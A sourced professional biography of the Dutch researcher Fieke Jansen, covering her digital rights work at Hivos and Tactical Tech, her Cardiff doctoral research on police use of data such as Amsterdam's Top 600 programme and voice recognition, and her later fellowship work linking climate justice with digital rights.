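# Fieke Jansen: a professional biography

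## Digital rights work at Hivos and Tactical Tech

Fieke Jansen is a Dutch researcher and advocate who studies the environmental harm caused by digital infrastructure, from cables and chips to the data centres that run AI. She founded the critical infrastructure lab with Niels ten Oever and Maxigas Dunajcsik, as the University of Amsterdam reported in *From geopolitics to geobacter* (2026). The Tech Policy Press profile *Fieke Jansen* lists her as a co-principal investigator at the lab and a postdoctoral researcher in media studies.

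Before her doctorate at Cardiff on police use of data, Jansen worked on digital rights at two non-governmental organisations, Hivos in the Netherlands and Tactical Tech in Berlin. The term covers human rights as they apply to digital technology, such as privacy and free expression online, and also the movement that defends them. Digital rights are at issue when the police arrest a blogger over a post, for example, or when a company records and sells a phone owner's movements.

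The related terms datafication and data justice come up throughout her career. Datafication means turning people and their activities into data that institutions use to make decisions, as when a lender judges an applicant partly by online behaviour. Data justice is an approach to judging such systems by their effects on social justice, not only on individual privacy. In the lending example, that includes asking which groups end up paying more for credit, as well as whether applicants agreed to the data collection.

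According to *Fieke Jansen*, a GISWatch author profile from her Hivos years, Jansen has a master's degree in international communication and an advanced master's in international development cooperation, and studied how people use media and digital technology for social change, including activism in repressive environments.

### Digital Natives with a Cause?

Hivos, short for Humanist Institute for Co-operation with Developing Countries, is a development organisation that funds and runs programmes abroad. Jansen worked there on internet freedom and on technology for transparency in the Global South. She also ran Digital Natives with a Cause?, a three-year inquiry by Hivos and the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bangalore. *Making a difference, online and offline* (Sathe, 2011), an article in the Indian news outlet LiveMint, gave her title as knowledge officer.

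The writer Marc Prensky coined "digital natives" in 2001 for people who grew up with digital technology. Much of the discussion about them assumed that they were alike everywhere, and it was usually conducted by other people. The inquiry focused on young people in Asia, Africa and Latin America who were using technology to change something in their immediate surroundings. In 2010 and 2011, around 80 people who called themselves digital natives met at workshops in Taiwan, South Africa and Chile, and a further meeting, the "Thinkathon", brought them together with academics, teachers, policymakers and companies. They discussed whether a person is born a digital native or becomes one, what part technology plays in civic action, how online activism relates to older social movements, and how citizens can sustain a campaign without an institution's support.

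The organisers let the participants set the agenda and did not expect the result. In *Digital AlterNatives with a Cause?*, the Centre for Internet and Society's introduction to the books that came out of the inquiry, Jansen and her co-editor Nishant Shah wrote that piracy, privacy, cyberbullying and sexting are missing from the collection because most participants had more pressing concerns. Privacy may have come up more than this suggests. Shah, who co-founded the Centre and directed its research, told Sathe that people at the different locations had talked about the traces they leave online, a "right to disconnect" and a "right to be forgotten".

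Shah and Jansen published the four books as free downloads in 2011, when the uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa had made "digital revolution" a common phrase. *To Be* is about identity, including whether digital natives are the same everywhere and who remains on the fringes as a "digital outcast". *To Think* deals with concepts and research methods. *To Act* collects case studies and first-hand accounts from campaigners. *To Connect* covers the people and organisations around digital natives, on the view that they do not work in isolation. Shah told Sathe that a digital native is someone whose life digital technology has significantly restructured and who sees in it a potential for change, a definition that has little to do with age.

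Maarten van den Berg reviewed the collection favourably for the development magazine *The Broker* in *Digital (Alter)Natives with a Cause?*, which the Centre later reposted. He was taken with the story of Manal Hassan, an Egyptian woman who felt trapped in Saudi Arabia after her family moved there. She started a blog about it, other Egyptian bloggers found her, women's rights organisations adopted her cause and a lawyer took her case. She had become a political actor more or less by accident, and van den Berg thought social scientists should take such accidents seriously. He also picked out a contribution by Yi Ping Zou, who warned that the same tools can serve vigilantes and "mob rule 2.0".

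He could not follow the editors' explanation for keeping the term "digital natives" despite its unwelcome associations. His more serious complaint was that the young people in the books seemed to him to come from relatively well-off families, while the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to technology, was "still very real".

That second complaint has some merit. Shah told Sathe that the expected discussions of the digital divide had not taken place, which he attributed to the organisers' decision not to impose their own concepts. The subject may also have been absent because people without an internet connection were unlikely to attend a workshop for self-described digital natives. The books are good evidence of what connected young activists cared about in 2010 and 2011, but much weaker evidence about young people in the Global South generally.

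### The Digital Defenders Partnership

Hassan got a lawyer and press coverage through her blog, but other people were arrested because of theirs. Jansen's next job at Hivos was to get help to people in that position.

Governments provided the money. In December 2011, fifteen of them, including the Netherlands, the United States, Kenya and Mexico, founded the Freedom Online Coalition at a conference in The Hague. The diplomatic group had thirty-five members by December 2022, according to DFRLab's *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition* (2022). Its central principle is that people have the same human rights online as offline. In their founding statement, the members objected to illicit monitoring, filtering, hacking, the arrest of internet users and complete network shutdowns, and promised to support people in repressive environments with project aid as well as diplomacy.

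The Freedom Online Coalition's *Terms of Reference* (2012) suggest why diplomacy needed a supplement. A member worried about a case would write to the others on a mailing list, the chairing country would decide whether to propose joint action, and the proposal would go ahead if nobody objected within a set period. This process can work against a draft law, but it is little use to a blogger whose accounts are under attack. Some members therefore agreed to pay for the Digital Defenders Partnership, a fund for rapid response projects that could give "immediate relief" to internet users facing repression. They launched it at the coalition's second conference, in Nairobi in September 2012.

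By then the Dutch, Estonian, British and American governments had pledged money and chosen Hivos to administer it. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, put the initial investment from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States at over 2.5 million euros, apparently combined. The Digital Defenders Partnership lists ministries and agencies of twelve countries that funded it between 2012 and 2022.

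Organisations and individuals who worked on digital emergencies competed for the grants. The money could be used to protect a blogger or activist under attack, set up an emergency internet connection where a government had cut or restricted access, or pay for tools for future crises. Some of the help reached activists directly, and some came through groups with the skills to assist them. In the later programme, according to Hivos, small emergency grants were under 10,000 euros and larger ones were up to 50,000, which is modest by the standards of development aid.

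Jansen ran the partnership from the start. The coalition's Nairobi document lists her as "Programme Director" and as the contact at Hivos for governments that might contribute, while her profiles from the following years call her "programme manager". Later biographies from the Elevate Festival (2015) in Graz and PublicSpaces (*Fieke Jansen*, from a 2023 conference) say that she set up the emergency programme as well as managing it. Speakers often supply such texts themselves, but the claim fits the dates. Frerieke van Bree (2022), in *One Decade Protecting Activists and Human Rights Defenders*, wrote that Hivos had hosted the partnership since 2013, and Jansen was already its contact for donors in September 2012. The idea and the funds came from the governments, so she can only have set up the working programme at Hivos. It still had only three staff when van Bree took over as programme manager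 in 2014.

*From digital threat to digital emergency*, a chapter Jansen wrote for GISWatch's *Communications surveillance* (2014), gives the clearest account of how she understood the work. The volume was part of a report series that Hivos co-published. Jansen defined a digital emergency as an urgent need for assistance arising from digital threats to the security of a person or organisation. She wrote that people had begun to use the phrase when President Hosni Mubarak cut off Egypt's internet during the 2011 protests. Her definition extends well beyond shutdowns to include stolen equipment, legal proceedings and bad security habits.

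She grouped attacks by where they strike. Some hit infrastructure, including the cables, exchange points and software that carry everyone's messages. She remarked that few people realise their communication relies on physical infrastructure. Her main example was Heartbleed, a flaw in the software that secured hundreds of thousands of websites. Jansen wrote that the US National Security Agency had known of it for at least two years and had used it to intercept traffic instead of getting it fixed. Her source was a Bloomberg report with a more cautious headline, in which the agency was "said to have" done so. She published the criticism under the name of the partnership, which counted the US State Department among its funders.

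Other attacks censor content, which governments can sometimes do without a law. Syrian activists believed that hackers loyal to President Bashar al-Assad were reporting the opposition's Facebook posts as "graphic content" so that the company would remove evidence of human rights violations. The remaining attacks profile people. During the protests in Kyiv in early 2014, phone users near the clashes were told by text message that they were on record as participants in a mass riot. Jansen noted that the records of who had been near the square still existed after the protesters won.

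She wrote that defenders were badly prepared because surveillance is invisible, security measures are a nuisance, and an activist in the middle of a crisis has more immediate worries. Few organisations had money for prevention or knew whom to call. People in earthquake zones keep torches and water ready, she wrote, but hardly anyone had an equivalent plan for a digital attack. She advised defenders to find a technical person they trusted before they needed one, work out who might target them, and agree on what to do if they were attacked. She also pointed readers to the Digital First Aid Kit, a guide for people who need to assess an attack themselves.

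The partnership outgrew this emergency model after she left. Ferro, Gsenger and Wagner (2022), in *External Mid-Term Evaluation of Digital Defenders Partnership*, described a programme with about 3.5 million euros a year, regional teams in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa, and long-term support alongside the emergency grants. They found that the people it supported had clearly benefited, and grantees spoke well of the application process. But the evaluators wanted simpler information about the grants, simpler awarding and reporting rules, and faster approval and payment, which is important for an emergency fund. The praise deserves some caution because the partnership commissioned the evaluation, and the evaluators chose the first round of interviewees from a list supplied by one of its staff. Jansen was involved at the beginning, but most of this growth happened under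 van Bree.

### The Politics of Data

Jansen moved to Berlin sometime between 2014 and October 2015 to work for the Tactical Technology Collective (Tactical Tech). By November 2015 she was project lead of its Politics of Data programme. re:publica's *Fieke Jansen* (2017), her speaker page for the Berlin technology conference, still lists that title.

Tactical Tech started in 2003 by helping activists and journalists use free and open-source software. In *From Information Activism to the Politics of Data*, Jansen's colleagues Maya Ganesh and Stephanie Hankey (2015) explained why that was no longer enough. Companies now kept records of nearly everything their users did, and Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had revealed how extensively governments used those records. Anyone with a phone was now at risk, not only dissidents pursued by the police. Ganesh and Hankey used "politics of data" to mean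 the technical, political and economic implications of using digital technology.

To explain this to the public, Tactical Tech used the image of a "digital shadow", meaning the traces people leave when they use the internet or a mobile phone. The organisation had defined the term this way in *Me & My Shadow* (2013), re:publica's announcement of an earlier workshop. Jansen explains how such a shadow forms most fully in her essay "If not us, who stores and owns our data?", in *AMRO Research Lab 2015* (2015), a collection from the Austrian net culture initiative servus.at.

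She began with location. A phone's location at night is probably its owner's home, and its location during the day is probably their workplace. Combined with a map, this data can show which doctor the owner visits and, with dates and times added, who attended a protest. A company that also has the locations of the owner's friends and relatives can work out who was in a room together. Most websites also contain trackers from other companies, which use people's browsing to build profiles of their age, gender and interests and may sell them.

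Some of the shadow comes from guesswork. Jansen gave the example of Renata, an invented student in Rio de Janeiro whose phone is at the university on most weekdays and in the Santa Teresa district until about four in the morning on Friday and Saturday nights. A data broker, a company that compiles and sells profiles, knows that many people with the same pattern look up vegetarian recipes and rock concerts, so it labels Renata a vegetarian rock fan. She has told nobody what she eats, and she has no say over which group the broker puts her in. The label is harmless here, but Jansen wrote that such group traits can also determine a person's credit rating and the offers they receive. Her reference on group profiles was an article on Tactical Tech's own website, so the essay is more useful as an explanation of group profiling than as evidence of how often it does harm.

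The essay ends with six pieces of advice: give away as little data as possible, block trackers, change default settings, keep separate identities for separate parts of life, use alternatives to the big commercial services, and look after basics such as strong passwords. Jansen pointed out that stricter Facebook settings hide a post from the public but not from Facebook. She added that companies and governments kept getting better at collecting data, while users were responsible for protecting themselves with tools that covered only part of their traces. All anyone could do was make things "a little less bad". When asked where the data was physically stored, she answered that it was in data centres all around the world and called this "not very exciting", although data centres later became her main subject.

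She also taught this material in workshops. In October 2015, she and her colleague Gabi Sobliye were listed for a day-long session at the Elevate Festival that started from the ten questions people most often ask about privacy. Elevate Festival's *Politics of Data* (2015) includes a few of them: whether WhatsApp is safe, what to use instead of Skype, and why anyone with nothing to hide should care. Participants were to work out short answers and then try them on people in Graz. In 2016 she taught at Art Meets Radical Openness, a festival in Linz. The festival's *Fieke Jansen* lists her sessions, which included "Disrupting your digital shadow", "Investigating your meta data" and "Pimp your Browser". Metadata is information about a communication, such as who called whom and for how long, as opposed to its content.

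Her colleagues Ganesh and Hankey questioned how much such teaching changes. They reported that use of Tactical Tech's online security toolkit had risen from 417,000 people in 2012 to 2.5 million by the end of 2014. That figure shows interest but not whether people changed their habits, and it covers a period before Jansen can be placed at the organisation. They compared privacy advice with recycling and switching off the lights. They argued that such small steps, even added together, would not "make a dent in the system", and that the decisions that mattered lay with companies and governments. They still thought the steps worth taking, since customers who leave can create a market for better alternatives and put pressure on lawmakers.

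Even if Renata followed all six of Jansen's suggestions, a broker could still sort her into a group based on what other people do. Jansen returned to the Linz festival in 2018 to give a keynote called "Blinded by Technology". At the time, she was a doctoral candidate at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, studying what happens when institutions use this kind of data to make decisions about people.

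## Doctoral research on police use of data at Cardiff University

Jansen did her doctorate at the Data Justice Lab, a research group in Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Culture that studies how datafication relates to social justice. Her doctorate was part of DATAJUSTICE, a project on datafication in policing, migration and low-wage labour. The European Research Council, the European Union's funding body for academic research, funded the project with a Starting Grant. Lina Dencik, who led the project, supervised Jansen. Galina Miazhevich and Arne Hintz, whom Cardiff University lists as a co-director of the lab, gave feedback.

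At Cardiff, Jansen studied data-driven policing, the use of large datasets and algorithms to identify people or to estimate who may offend or where. She had previously worked at Tactical Tech, where she explained to the public how companies sort people into groups. A police label can lead officers to visit someone's home, which is more serious than the cheap loan a person may miss because of a data broker's mistake.

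The best-known tools of this kind predict where crime will happen. In *The full force of the state* (2020), a set of seminar slides, Jansen distinguished models that use only the type, time and location of past crimes from those that add information such as the weather, public events and the distance to a motorway. Both kinds depend on police records, which reflect where officers have been active as well as where crime has happened. If officers patrol one neighbourhood heavily, they record more offences there, and the model's predictions lead them back. Most research on this problem came from the United States, and much less was known about how European forces used data or why they wanted it.

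### Research design

In her thesis, *Data-driven policing*, Jansen asked what data-driven policing is actually like and how datafication affects the power of the police. She submitted the thesis in January 2022. The university's repository lists her under the first name Josephina.

The DATAJUSTICE project's *Law enforcement and policing* outlined three case studies, technical analysis of data and algorithms, and research into the experiences of particular communities. Jansen ultimately did two case studies and relied mostly on interviews with people who built, used, supervised or opposed the tools.

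She conducted 56 semi-structured interviews, in which she could follow up on the answers to prepared questions. Twelve were with experts and 24 with police practitioners, a group that also included city officials and regulators. The other 20 were with "civic actors", meaning people who worked on digital rights, human rights or racial justice, or with communities that the police targeted. Between 2018 and 2021 she also sat in on police and campaigners' meetings, some closed to the public. She checked what people told her against grey literature, such as official reports, training manuals and police presentations.

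The abstract refers to "three countries", Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but some cases come from other places. Police in those three countries were trying out many kinds of tools and had what Jansen called "just-do-it" cultures. She treated Brussels as a separate site because the European Union funds research on police technology and sets data protection rules for the police. Denmark is represented by a single police official, whom she added because he was vocal in European debates. One of the biometric projects was international. British officers would not discuss facial recognition on the record, so she studied biometrics mainly outside the United Kingdom.

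Jansen began by surveying what the police were buying and testing, and found that most projects never reached daily use. She therefore compared two functions, risk scoring and biometric recognition, across several forces instead of following one product. Risk scoring ranks or labels people by their estimated likelihood of committing or suffering a crime, and biometric recognition identifies people by bodily traits such as face or voice.

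### Amsterdam's Top 600

Amsterdam's Top 600 was the only one of the four risk-scoring programmes in the thesis that was in use when Jansen did her interviews. The city started it in 2011 after fatal robberies of a shop and a jeweller. Politicians believed that arrest and punishment were not deterring a small group of repeat offenders. They wanted to identify these people and intervene in their lives over a long period. The programme focused on "high-impact crimes", which included robbery, burglary, assault and murder.

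The selection began with police databases. A chief information officer who knew the programme told Jansen that about fifteen thousand people in the databases were connected to a high-impact crime in the previous five years. Analysts kept those whom the police had arrested as suspects in such a crime in those five years and had suspected of a felony in the past two. Jansen's summary joins these conditions with "and/or", so the rule may have been looser. Two to three thousand names remained, and the analysts cut the list further by shortening the time periods.

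They then compared the names with the public prosecutor's records. To qualify, a person must have appeared before an examining magistrate in the past five years, had at least three contacts with prosecutors and been convicted at least once. For people under 21, two contacts and one conviction were enough, as was a conviction for a high-impact crime. The analysts produced a new shortlist twice a year. The city, the police, prosecutors, the public health service and other authorities discussed it and decided on the final list.

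People on the list got more attention from the police, including surveillance and arrest, and more help with problems such as debt, unemployment and addiction. The authorities made one organisation responsible for coordinating all of this. They also tried to stop younger siblings from offending, which brought the rest of the family into the programme.

The Top 600 did not calculate anyone's probability of reoffending. The information officer said that people on the list had a criminal history and might offend again, but "it is not always certain how big this risk exactly is". Some people just below the cut-off had as many problems as those above it. Others were left off the list because prosecutors had charged them with an offence outside the category, such as kidnapping. Staff knew about some of these cases but would not make exceptions, because the criteria were also the legal justification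 for putting anybody on the list.

At first the analysts used only police data. They added the prosecutor's records so that people would be selected for their own conduct and not for how often officers had stopped them. The information officer said this also gave the selection "a certain legitimacy". It can only have solved part of the problem, since prosecutors mostly deal with people the police bring to them, and a heavily policed neighbourhood would still supply more names.

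When high-impact crime fell, the city expanded the programme to drugs and violence. Politicians were worried about young men whom drug gangs might recruit, and the analysts had to turn this worry into selection rules. They chose people under thirty with a recent arrest for selling hard drugs, another for violence, threats or weapons, and certain previous sentences. Young men whom the politicians had described as vulnerable entered the programme as potential criminals. Jansen objected that police data include what people have done wrong but not the job, supportive family or good friends that might keep them out of trouble.

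Jansen did not measure whether the Top 600 reduced crime. In her methods chapter, she warned against crediting a policing programme with a fall in crime that might have other causes, such as cheaper electronics or better welfare services.

### Voice recognition in SiiP

SiiP, the Speaker Identification Integrated Project, was a European Union research project to help police identify unknown speakers. Nineteen partners from law enforcement, industry and universities worked on it from 2014 to 2018, according to INTERPOL's *Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP)*. Participants told Jansen that police sometimes had only a voice to work with. One mentioned the Islamic State group's execution videos, in which some killers covered their faces.

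The software compares a recording of an unknown person with voices from police databases, intercepted phone calls or social media. It also estimates the speaker's gender, age, language and accent. Investigators can use this profile to narrow a search, for example to YouTube recordings of adult men who speak Arabic with a Saudi accent. The search then includes everyone who fits the description, even if they have nothing in common with the suspect except how they speak.

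The project's programme manager thought the profiles also protected innocent people, because police listening to a suspect's phone could filter out relatives' voices. Jansen was not convinced. The same technique can be used in other investigations to collect data on innocent strangers, and the police decide how to use it.

The Intercept (2018) also raised the objection that people whose recordings are taken from YouTube and Facebook may not know that the police have their voice. It reported an Interpol survey of 91 police departments in 69 countries, more than half of which already used automated speaker identification. SiiP therefore extended something that many forces were already doing.

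Jansen also wrote about the project with Dencik and Javier Sánchez-Monedero, another DATAJUSTICE researcher, in *Biometric identity systems in law enforcement and the politics of (voice)recognition* (*Big Data & Society*, 2021). She cites their work in her thesis for the point that identification lets authorities connect data from separate systems to one person.

### Why the police wanted the tools

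Jansen found that police turn to data to fix problems they see in their own organisation and to look like the modern, competent force they think the public expects. She called this "organisational optimisation logic". Researchers usually explained police interest in data as a search for efficiency, which Jansen thought was only part of the answer.

Her best example comes from the West Midlands in England. The consultancy Accenture, which was helping the police force there modernise its technology, analysed police records and found a link between being caught in a group offence before the age of eleven and serious violence later in life. The police thought acting on this would be too contentious, so they applied the same approach to known adult offenders instead, to predict who would move on to more harmful crimes. A detective superintendent told Jansen that if the force had been asked for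 its most pressing problem, this "probably would not be it". The project's main purpose was to show that an in-house data science team was worth having.

The Belgian federal police tested facial recognition at Brussels Airport in Zaventem after the 2016 bombings. The system compared travellers with a list of about twenty wanted criminals and some airport staff who had agreed to take part. An officer checked the results only occasionally. The system once matched a young blonde woman with a man in his sixties who had glasses and a moustache. The police nevertheless issued a press statement about the trial to show that they were making an extra effort after the attacks. The Belgian supervisory body for police data learned of the trial from that statement and stopped it.

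Efficiency explains more about why the Dutch police adopted Catch, their system for comparing faces. Before they had it, officers looked through photographs by hand, asked colleagues or showed a suspect's picture on national television. Catch searches 2.4 million photographs of suspects and produces a shortlist, which two experts check independently. The forensic department reports the more cautious of their conclusions. But a sense of crisis also played a part. Senior officers ordered the system sooner than planned because they suspected that someone involved in the Brussels attacks was hiding among asylum seekers in the Netherlands.

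Some practitioners had moral reasons. ProKid, another Dutch programme, was the idea of a forensic psychologist who had noticed that many long-term prisoners first came into contact with the police before they were twelve. She thought it was wrong to wait until such children were old enough to prosecute. Her colleagues were less sure, and managers worried that neighbourhood officers would start doing social workers' jobs and that the public would blame the police for every crime that a score had seemed to predict.

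### Objections from campaigners

Campaigners questioned whether early attention would help. They described a "criminal justice trap", in which one contact with the police makes the next more likely and a young person becomes known to the authorities through a series of small events. A racial justice advocate said she might think differently if the people on these lists were getting therapeutic support, but that austerity had "decimated" Britain's public services. The Dutch information officer, by contrast, said the Top 600's interventions took a lot of time and energy. Whether such a programme helps people depends largely on how much care they receive, which Jansen's interviews cannot establish.

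At campaigners' meetings she also heard about families who had called the emergency services during domestic violence. The police had recorded the calls under the children's names and marked the children as at risk, and the families were then reluctant to call again. She gives no figures for how common this was.

Police and campaigners also disagreed about what would make a tool acceptable. The Dutch force's lead biometrics specialist said that complaints about racial bias in facial recognition rested on misread studies and poor products, and that bias in his own supplier's system was "almost undetectable". A digital rights advocate had anticipated this type of argument. The advocate objected to systems that work badly, but thought greater accuracy would not make them acceptable, because a system that works very well is a better instrument of surveillance.

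The police described pilots as a way to learn, while campaigners said a technology could become routine during a pilot before anyone had debated whether to allow it. Information was also hard to get. A year after requesting documents under freedom of information law, a Dutch privacy advocate had received only a student's master's thesis.

Jansen found that some of the campaigners objected mainly to surveillance, some to human rights violations, and others to how police had treated Black and Brown communities long before they had these tools. She called the struggle over which objections get heard the "politics of injustice". One racial justice advocate recalled her first meeting with digital rights campaigners, where she and one other person were the only people of colour. When a man there was excited that technology "opens all sorts of doors" for discussing racism with the police, she wondered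 what he thought communities had been doing for the past forty years.

Funding and court decisions made this imbalance worse. Advocates said that funders preferred projects with a digital element, and a legal practitioner told Jansen that courts often decided cases on privacy grounds without considering discrimination. Jansen was criticising a field she knew from years of work in digital rights organisations. Her evidence is a small set of personal accounts, including warm ones from some advocates who had recently started working with digital rights groups.

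The thesis ends with the concept of "data legitimacy", which concerns how using data affects the police's claim to legitimate power. Jansen built on the work of the criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe, who describe legitimacy as a dialogue in which the police claim a right to their power, various publics accept or dispute the claim, and the police respond. Politicians and oversight bodies can strengthen or weaken the claim. In Jansen's account, data help the police look competent and make their decisions look neutral. Data also change the dispute over legitimacy, because the police can answer a complaint about a database more easily than a complaint about policing.

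The West Midlands model shows how this can happen. An independent ethics committee questioned the use of stop-and-search records, in which people of colour are over-represented, and the developers had stopped using them by the time Jansen completed her thesis. An adviser to the elected police commissioner worried more broadly that a more efficient system might simply speed up punishment, which removing one database does not address. Still, the committee did raise a concern about race, so technical scrutiny does not always push racism out of the discussion.

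### Limits of the research

Jansen acknowledged that she met only officers willing to talk to an outsider, and that some people working on controversial risk-scoring projects had ignored or refused her requests. She noted that being a white Dutch woman affected her interviews with people who worked against racism. Her cases were too limited to compare countries systematically, and she was unsure how far the findings would apply elsewhere, including in southern and eastern Europe.

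The most important gap is that Jansen did not interview the people the police had scored or identified. She explained that most of the tools were not yet in use and that she did not want to drop into a community just to collect material. The first reason does not apply to the Top 600, which had been running for about ten years when she finished. Readers learn how officials chose six hundred people and what campaigners thought of such lists, but not what it was like to be on one. She recommended that future researchers study tools already in everyday use and work with the affected communities.

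### After the doctorate

Jansen stayed at the Data Justice Lab as a postdoctoral researcher, working on datafication and labour in the Netherlands. According to her participant biography for Culturopolis, an event in Barcelona, she was then interested more broadly in how data systems, especially those of public institutions, change power relationships in society.

In her thesis acknowledgements, Jansen thanked several people who were important to her work outside Cardiff. She thanked Corinne Cath-Speth for their shared criticism of "safeguarding", which she described as a way of making repressive public systems seem less repressive. The two had also written *Dutch Comfort* (2021), an article on the limits of the registers in which cities list the algorithms they use. Michelle Thorne, thanked for her constant encouragement, linked Jansen to her next field, climate justice. Niels ten Oever,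 later a co-founder of the critical infrastructure lab, had read the first draft of the entire thesis, and Jansen called him the only person "crazy enough" to volunteer to do so.

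## Two fellowships and the turn to climate justice

Jansen became interested in the environment while she was still working on her doctorate. In 2019 she became a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. According to the Green Web Foundation's *Framing the climate crisis as a core digital rights issue*, her interest in the relationship between AI and the environment began during that fellowship. She then took a second fellowship at the Green Web Foundation, which works towards an internet that runs without fossil fuels. One biography calls her an intern at both organisations, but Mozilla's profile and the Green Web Foundation both list her as a fellow.

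### Data Wear

The Mozilla Foundation's *Data Wear* (2021) presents the main product of Jansen's surveillance project at Mozilla, the Low Tech Canvas Against High Tech Surveillance, a set of guides she developed with eleven collaborators. Property developers in central London had experimented with facial recognition on passers-by, and drones had helped to enforce the Covid-19 lockdown in Brussels. The canvas was for people outside the small circle of policymakers and campaigners who discussed such systems in any depth.

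Each guide covers one technology, such as facial recognition, thermal imaging or Wi-Fi tracking, which uses sensors to follow people by their phones' signals. It starts with a short explanation and exercises in spotting the equipment in the street. It then describes small countermeasures, such as face paint to confuse facial recognition or a Faraday bag to block a phone's signals. It ends with ways for users to help redesign their neighbourhood, which the project called "the only long-term strategy to ensure privacy in public spaces".

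The countermeasures are temporary by design. A phone in a Faraday bag cannot receive calls, so its owner will soon take it out, and meanwhile the sensor keeps tracking everyone else. Jansen's privacy advice at Tactical Tech had the same weakness. The canvas also offered residents tactics for negotiating a say in decisions about their neighbourhood, but they would still need a developer or council willing to negotiate.

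### From every harm to one audience

Jansen was one of five fellows in the Green Web Foundation's programme, which Mozilla supported to help people from the digital rights field work on climate justice. Climate justice is the view that societies should fairly share the harms of climate change and the costs of acting on it.

In the Green Web Foundation's *Open Green Web Syllabus Update*, an interview from the start of the programme, Jansen said she wanted to learn from people who had fought industrial policy in energy and agriculture. She had learned from social and racial justice groups that digital rights campaigners should begin by listening, which would help them stop putting technology at the centre of every problem and look at who holds power. She objected to treating the state as a neutral lawmaker, because it also invests in, buys and uses technology.

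These ideas connect Jansen's work on policing fairly closely to her work on the environment. In her thesis, she studied police tools that affect communities with little say over them, and people who live beside a mine or a data centre can also have little say over it.

She wrote that her fellowship began with "wanting to do everything". She planned to learn about all the environmental harms of internet infrastructure and link them to the social justice debates gaining ground among digital rights groups. But "soon life took over", and she narrowed her aim to convincing the foundations that fund digital rights work that the climate crisis was a core issue for them. This was practical because funders influence which subjects campaigners can afford to take up, as advocates had told her during her doctorate.

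She had already tried the idea out on funders with Michelle Thorne, who led Mozilla's work on a sustainable internet. In March 2021, a month after Mozilla published Data Wear, the two brought funders together for a session at MozFest, Mozilla's festival. Jansen described the session in *Framing the climate crisis as a digital rights issue*, a February 2022 Green Web Foundation post. Most of the funders were new to the subject. After an hour they agreed that it was urgent, but many did not know what the issues were, where to start or whether they had a role.

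### The research for funders

Mozilla, the Ford Foundation and Ariadne, a European network of funders, started a research project in October 2021 to answer these questions. Jansen helped them decide what they wanted to know, select the researchers who carried it out, and review the results.

The Engine Room, a non-profit that helps civil society groups use technology and data, wrote a survey of the field. Seven shorter briefs accompanied it. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society organisations, wrote four of them, on mining, governance, disinformation and the gaps between the two movements in the Global South. The Open Environmental Data Project and Open Climate wrote two. BSR, an organisation that works with large companies on sustainability, wrote one about social media and climate science.

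Philea's *Responsible grantmaking at the intersection of climate justice and digital rights*, which names Jansen and Richman as contacts, summarises the results. Data centres and devices consume energy, water, land and minerals, and companies can use intellectual property and security rules to hide the amounts. Fossil fuel companies spread misleading claims through social media advertising. Opponents of environmental activists have used online platforms to identify and harass them, and in some cases have later killed them. APC asked whether campaigners could use the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, to find out what resources data centres consume.

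The Ford Foundation's *Intersections of Digital Rights and Environmental and Climate Justice* also concluded from The Engine Room's survey that digital rights groups in the Global South had long been working on the connection between mining and technology, and that groups in the North should follow their lead.

The funders introduced this research with a slogan that is weaker than the findings, calling the internet "the world's largest coal-powered machine". On Mozilla's project page, *How Digital Rights and Climate Justice Intersect*, Thorne made a different claim, calling it the largest "fossil-fuel powered machine". Both claims depend on what counts as part of the internet, such as whether to include everyone's phones and laptops.

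Before the reports came out in July 2022, Jansen presented the briefs at a meeting in Lille in late April, which more than 35 people from digital rights funds attended. She organised it with Thorne and Maya Richman, a consultant to Ariadne. According to MozFest's *Maya Richman*, Richman had also worked with The Engine Room and been a Mozilla fellow. The organisers had interviewed some of the attendees beforehand, and several wanted to begin with the meaning of "digital rights" and "climate justice".

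In the Green Web Foundation's *Talking climate with digital rights funders*, her account of the day, Jansen wrote that funders asked what "green tech" really means, how to get away from stories of constant growth, and whether climate groups were interested in technology beyond digital security. Ideas for the future included agreeing on priorities and paying into a pooled fund. Jansen concluded that funders were ready to start work. The grants that the group later made are better evidence of this, because people who travel to such a meeting are probably more willing than most.

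### What Jansen changed her mind about

In the Green Web Foundation's *5 things I learned in my Green Web Fellowship*, Jansen described five changes in her thinking. She was used to being an expert but did not know the history or language of her new subject. She decided to learn in public instead of waiting until she had mastered it.

She also stopped assuming that everyone understood her terms. In her February 2022 post, she had tried to define digital rights as actors and activities that centre digital technologies "in their work to create an equitable and sustainable world". The definition is so broad that the climate crisis is automatically a digital rights issue, because sustainability is already a goal of digital rights work. It also leaves out rights, which are the reason a funder might see privacy, but not mining, as part of its work.

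Jansen's most important change of mind was about politics. She had thought that a shared goal meant shared politics, until she read APC's comparison of the two movements. Environmental groups usually treat agribusiness and energy companies as opponents, while some digital rights groups work with large technology companies or join programmes started by them. Jansen called this realisation an "aha moment". She traced the difference to the early digital rights campaigners, who fought state surveillance and tried to create free online spaces that people and technology companies would govern together. She acknowledged that this was a generalisation, but thought the movements would have to resolve the conflict to work together.

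The climate justice movement has a different background. *Environmental Justice, Climate Justice and the Space of Digital Rights* (Open Environmental Data Project and Open Climate, 2022) cites a description of it as a loose merger of environmental justice campaigners, opponents of corporate globalisation and organisations involved in the UN climate talks. The research Jansen helped to commission contained the same disagreement. The Engine Room urged scrutiny of technology companies' environmental pledges, while BSR's approach is to work with companies.

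Jansen also became wary of using one movement to serve the goals of another. She had once put technology at the centre of both problems and solutions, but now tried to start from what people were already doing. For digital rights funders, this meant offering something tangible that they could connect to their existing grants, so she wrote a post on the politics of data centres.

### "The Climate Crisis Is a Digital Rights Crisis"

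By January 2023 Jansen was a postdoctoral researcher in Amsterdam. That month she organised a workshop titled "The climate crisis is a key digital rights issue" at Privacy Camp, a digital rights conference in Brussels. The *Privacy Camp 2023 Programme* (2023) from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, allots the workshop eighty minutes.

After introductions by the speakers, participants were to choose two of four topics to discuss in small groups: which issues belonged on the policy agenda, where Europe makes the relevant decisions, how to frame a "green" internet, and who the allies and adversaries were. A question in the announcement was how to make things actually better, not just "a little less bad", the phrase Jansen had used about privacy measures in 2015.

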